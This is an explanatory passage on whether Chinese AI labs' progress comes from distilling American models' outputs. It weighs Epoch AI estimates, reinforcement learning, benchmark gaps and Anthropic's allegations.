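The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that since January 2026 the most capable models with published parameters have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

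Companies that copied each new model would likely lag a few months behind it, since they have to wait for its release and then train their own. So would companies that worked independently with less computing power, so the size of the lag doesn't show which is happening.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI tried to estimate directly how much a developer saves by training on a rival's outputs. The estimate matters because Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Epoch AI based it on models trained on R1's outputs and on two comparisons.

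- The developers of Olmo 3 matched or beat the best open models of the same size using about a sixth of the tokens. Their method included distillation among other improvements, so six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

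Epoch AI concluded that distillation probably lets a company get close to the leaders' general ability with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill. If distillation cut the computation needed for general ability to a quarter, a company with a tenth of its competitor's computing power would still need 2.5 times as much as it has. Epoch AI presents its conclusion as a weak guess, and the evidence supports nothing stronger, partly because the 56% comes from the kind of test on which the 2023 imitators had looked close to ChatGPT.

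### How much reinforcement learning accounts for

Lambert doubts that copying is a crucial factor in the later training of Chinese models. He accepts that data from the best model can greatly improve a skill for which a company has no training process of its own. But he notes that researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, so using them well is a research problem in itself. His main argument is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts. A competitor's answers cannot replace these attempts, and generating them takes most of the computation.

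Other developers go further and argue that copied answers mainly give a model a starting point, from which it can solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to have correct answers to reward. Even that start is optional, as DeepSeek showed with the version of R1 that learned to reason from rewards alone. They say the hard parts are building varied tasks and grading them reliably, which each company has to learn for itself. If they are right, cutting off access to American models would slow Chinese companies only a little.

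Inkling fits this account. Its developers began the last phase of training with SFT on open models' outputs, then used most of that phase's computation for reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 on graduate-level science questions (87.2% against 87.9%) but higher on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work (63.8% against 51.3%). It also scored 7 points higher on factual recall, presumably because of its own pretraining. A student model can therefore surpass its teacher, but we can't tell how much Kimi's outputs helped without a version of Inkling trained without them.

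A strong model can also supply parts of the reinforcement learning, so copied answers and a developer's own reinforcement learning are harder to separate than these arguments imply. Anthropic's reports describe DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against written criteria, Zhipu using it to write tasks and tests, and Xiaomi using it to rebuild the software environments a model practises in. In February, Lambert thought the grading requests were very unlikely to have served a live training run, because they came from too many separate places, and he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek was about 80 times that, so at least his judgement of DeepSeek needs revising.

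Those who think copying matters little point out that American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields solve problems and write out their reasoning, which is loosely a form of distillation from people. They argue that Chinese companies could hire experts too, but train on models' answers because it is cheaper and less trouble for much the same quality. The price differences in the study by Banerjee's group make that plausible.

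An expert can write answers that no existing model can produce. A competitor's outputs therefore come closest to replacing human demonstrations at a company that is trying to catch up. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so it needs people, reinforcement learning or its own unreleased models.

### Benchmarks that flatter

Lambert also thinks that because good scores win them attention, Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI raises a similar worry about distilled models in general. Thinking Machines Lab's results allow a rough check. The table gives averages of those results for six open models (Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and three closed ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol).

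| Test | Open models | Closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 96.6 | 99.4 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 88.5 | 93.6 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 54.6 | 66.3 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 64.9 | 82.6 | 18 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 41.2 | 72.4 | 31 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for wrong answers) | −1.2 | 31.7 | 33 |

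The open models nearly match the closed ones on competition mathematics, trailing by less than one problem in 30, but they are far behind on factual recall. The mathematics gap is small partly because every model is near the top of the scale, much as in Alpaca's blind comparison. Epoch AI's index combines benchmarks, so its four-month lag would change with a different mix. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below all six open models.

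Weak factual recall is poor evidence that a model was trained on a rival's outputs, even though a teacher's facts are hard to pass on by SFT. The lowest SimpleQA Verified score in the table, 32.4%, belongs to Nvidia's model, and Nvidia is not among the companies accused of copying. DeepSeek is, yet its model has the highest score among the open models, 57.0%. Differences in size and pretraining data could explain the scores as well as copying could, and the makers of the closed models publish neither.

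### Why the cases do not settle the cause

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Settling the question would require comparing two versions of the same commercial model, one trained with American models' outputs and one without. DeepSeek ran a similar experiment when it compared distillation and reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 32B, but it used a small model and its own data.

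The timing gives some reason to doubt the official's view. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, plots the gap between the best US and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. By its approximate readings, the gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the collection that the three agencies date from "at least late 2024", and the gap widened during it. Companies may have copied earlier without anyone noticing, and copying may have stopped the gap from growing further. The think tank wants stronger measures against distillation, but it warns that "Convergence does not establish causation" and treats Anthropic's counts as unverified allegations.

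Chinese companies could also have copied ideas rather than answers. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computation, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to their knowing it could be done. An outsider who sees only the finished models can't distinguish the effect of that knowledge from the effect of training on o1's outputs.

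Each party also has an interest in its version. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argued in its February post that Chinese progress would otherwise look like proof that those limits don't work, when the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Chinese officials have equally good reasons to call the practice ordinary. Anthropic's interests don't make its counts wrong, and only Anthropic has the records to produce them. The counts show that companies collected its models' outputs, but Anthropic is inferring that this explains the companies' progress, which is the claim that matters most for chip policy.

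A better test may come as American developers make their outputs harder to collect. Chinese models should then fall further behind if copying is the main cause, but the gap should barely change if reinforcement learning matters more. However, the United States announced tighter limits on chip sales to China in November 2026, which could also widen the gap.
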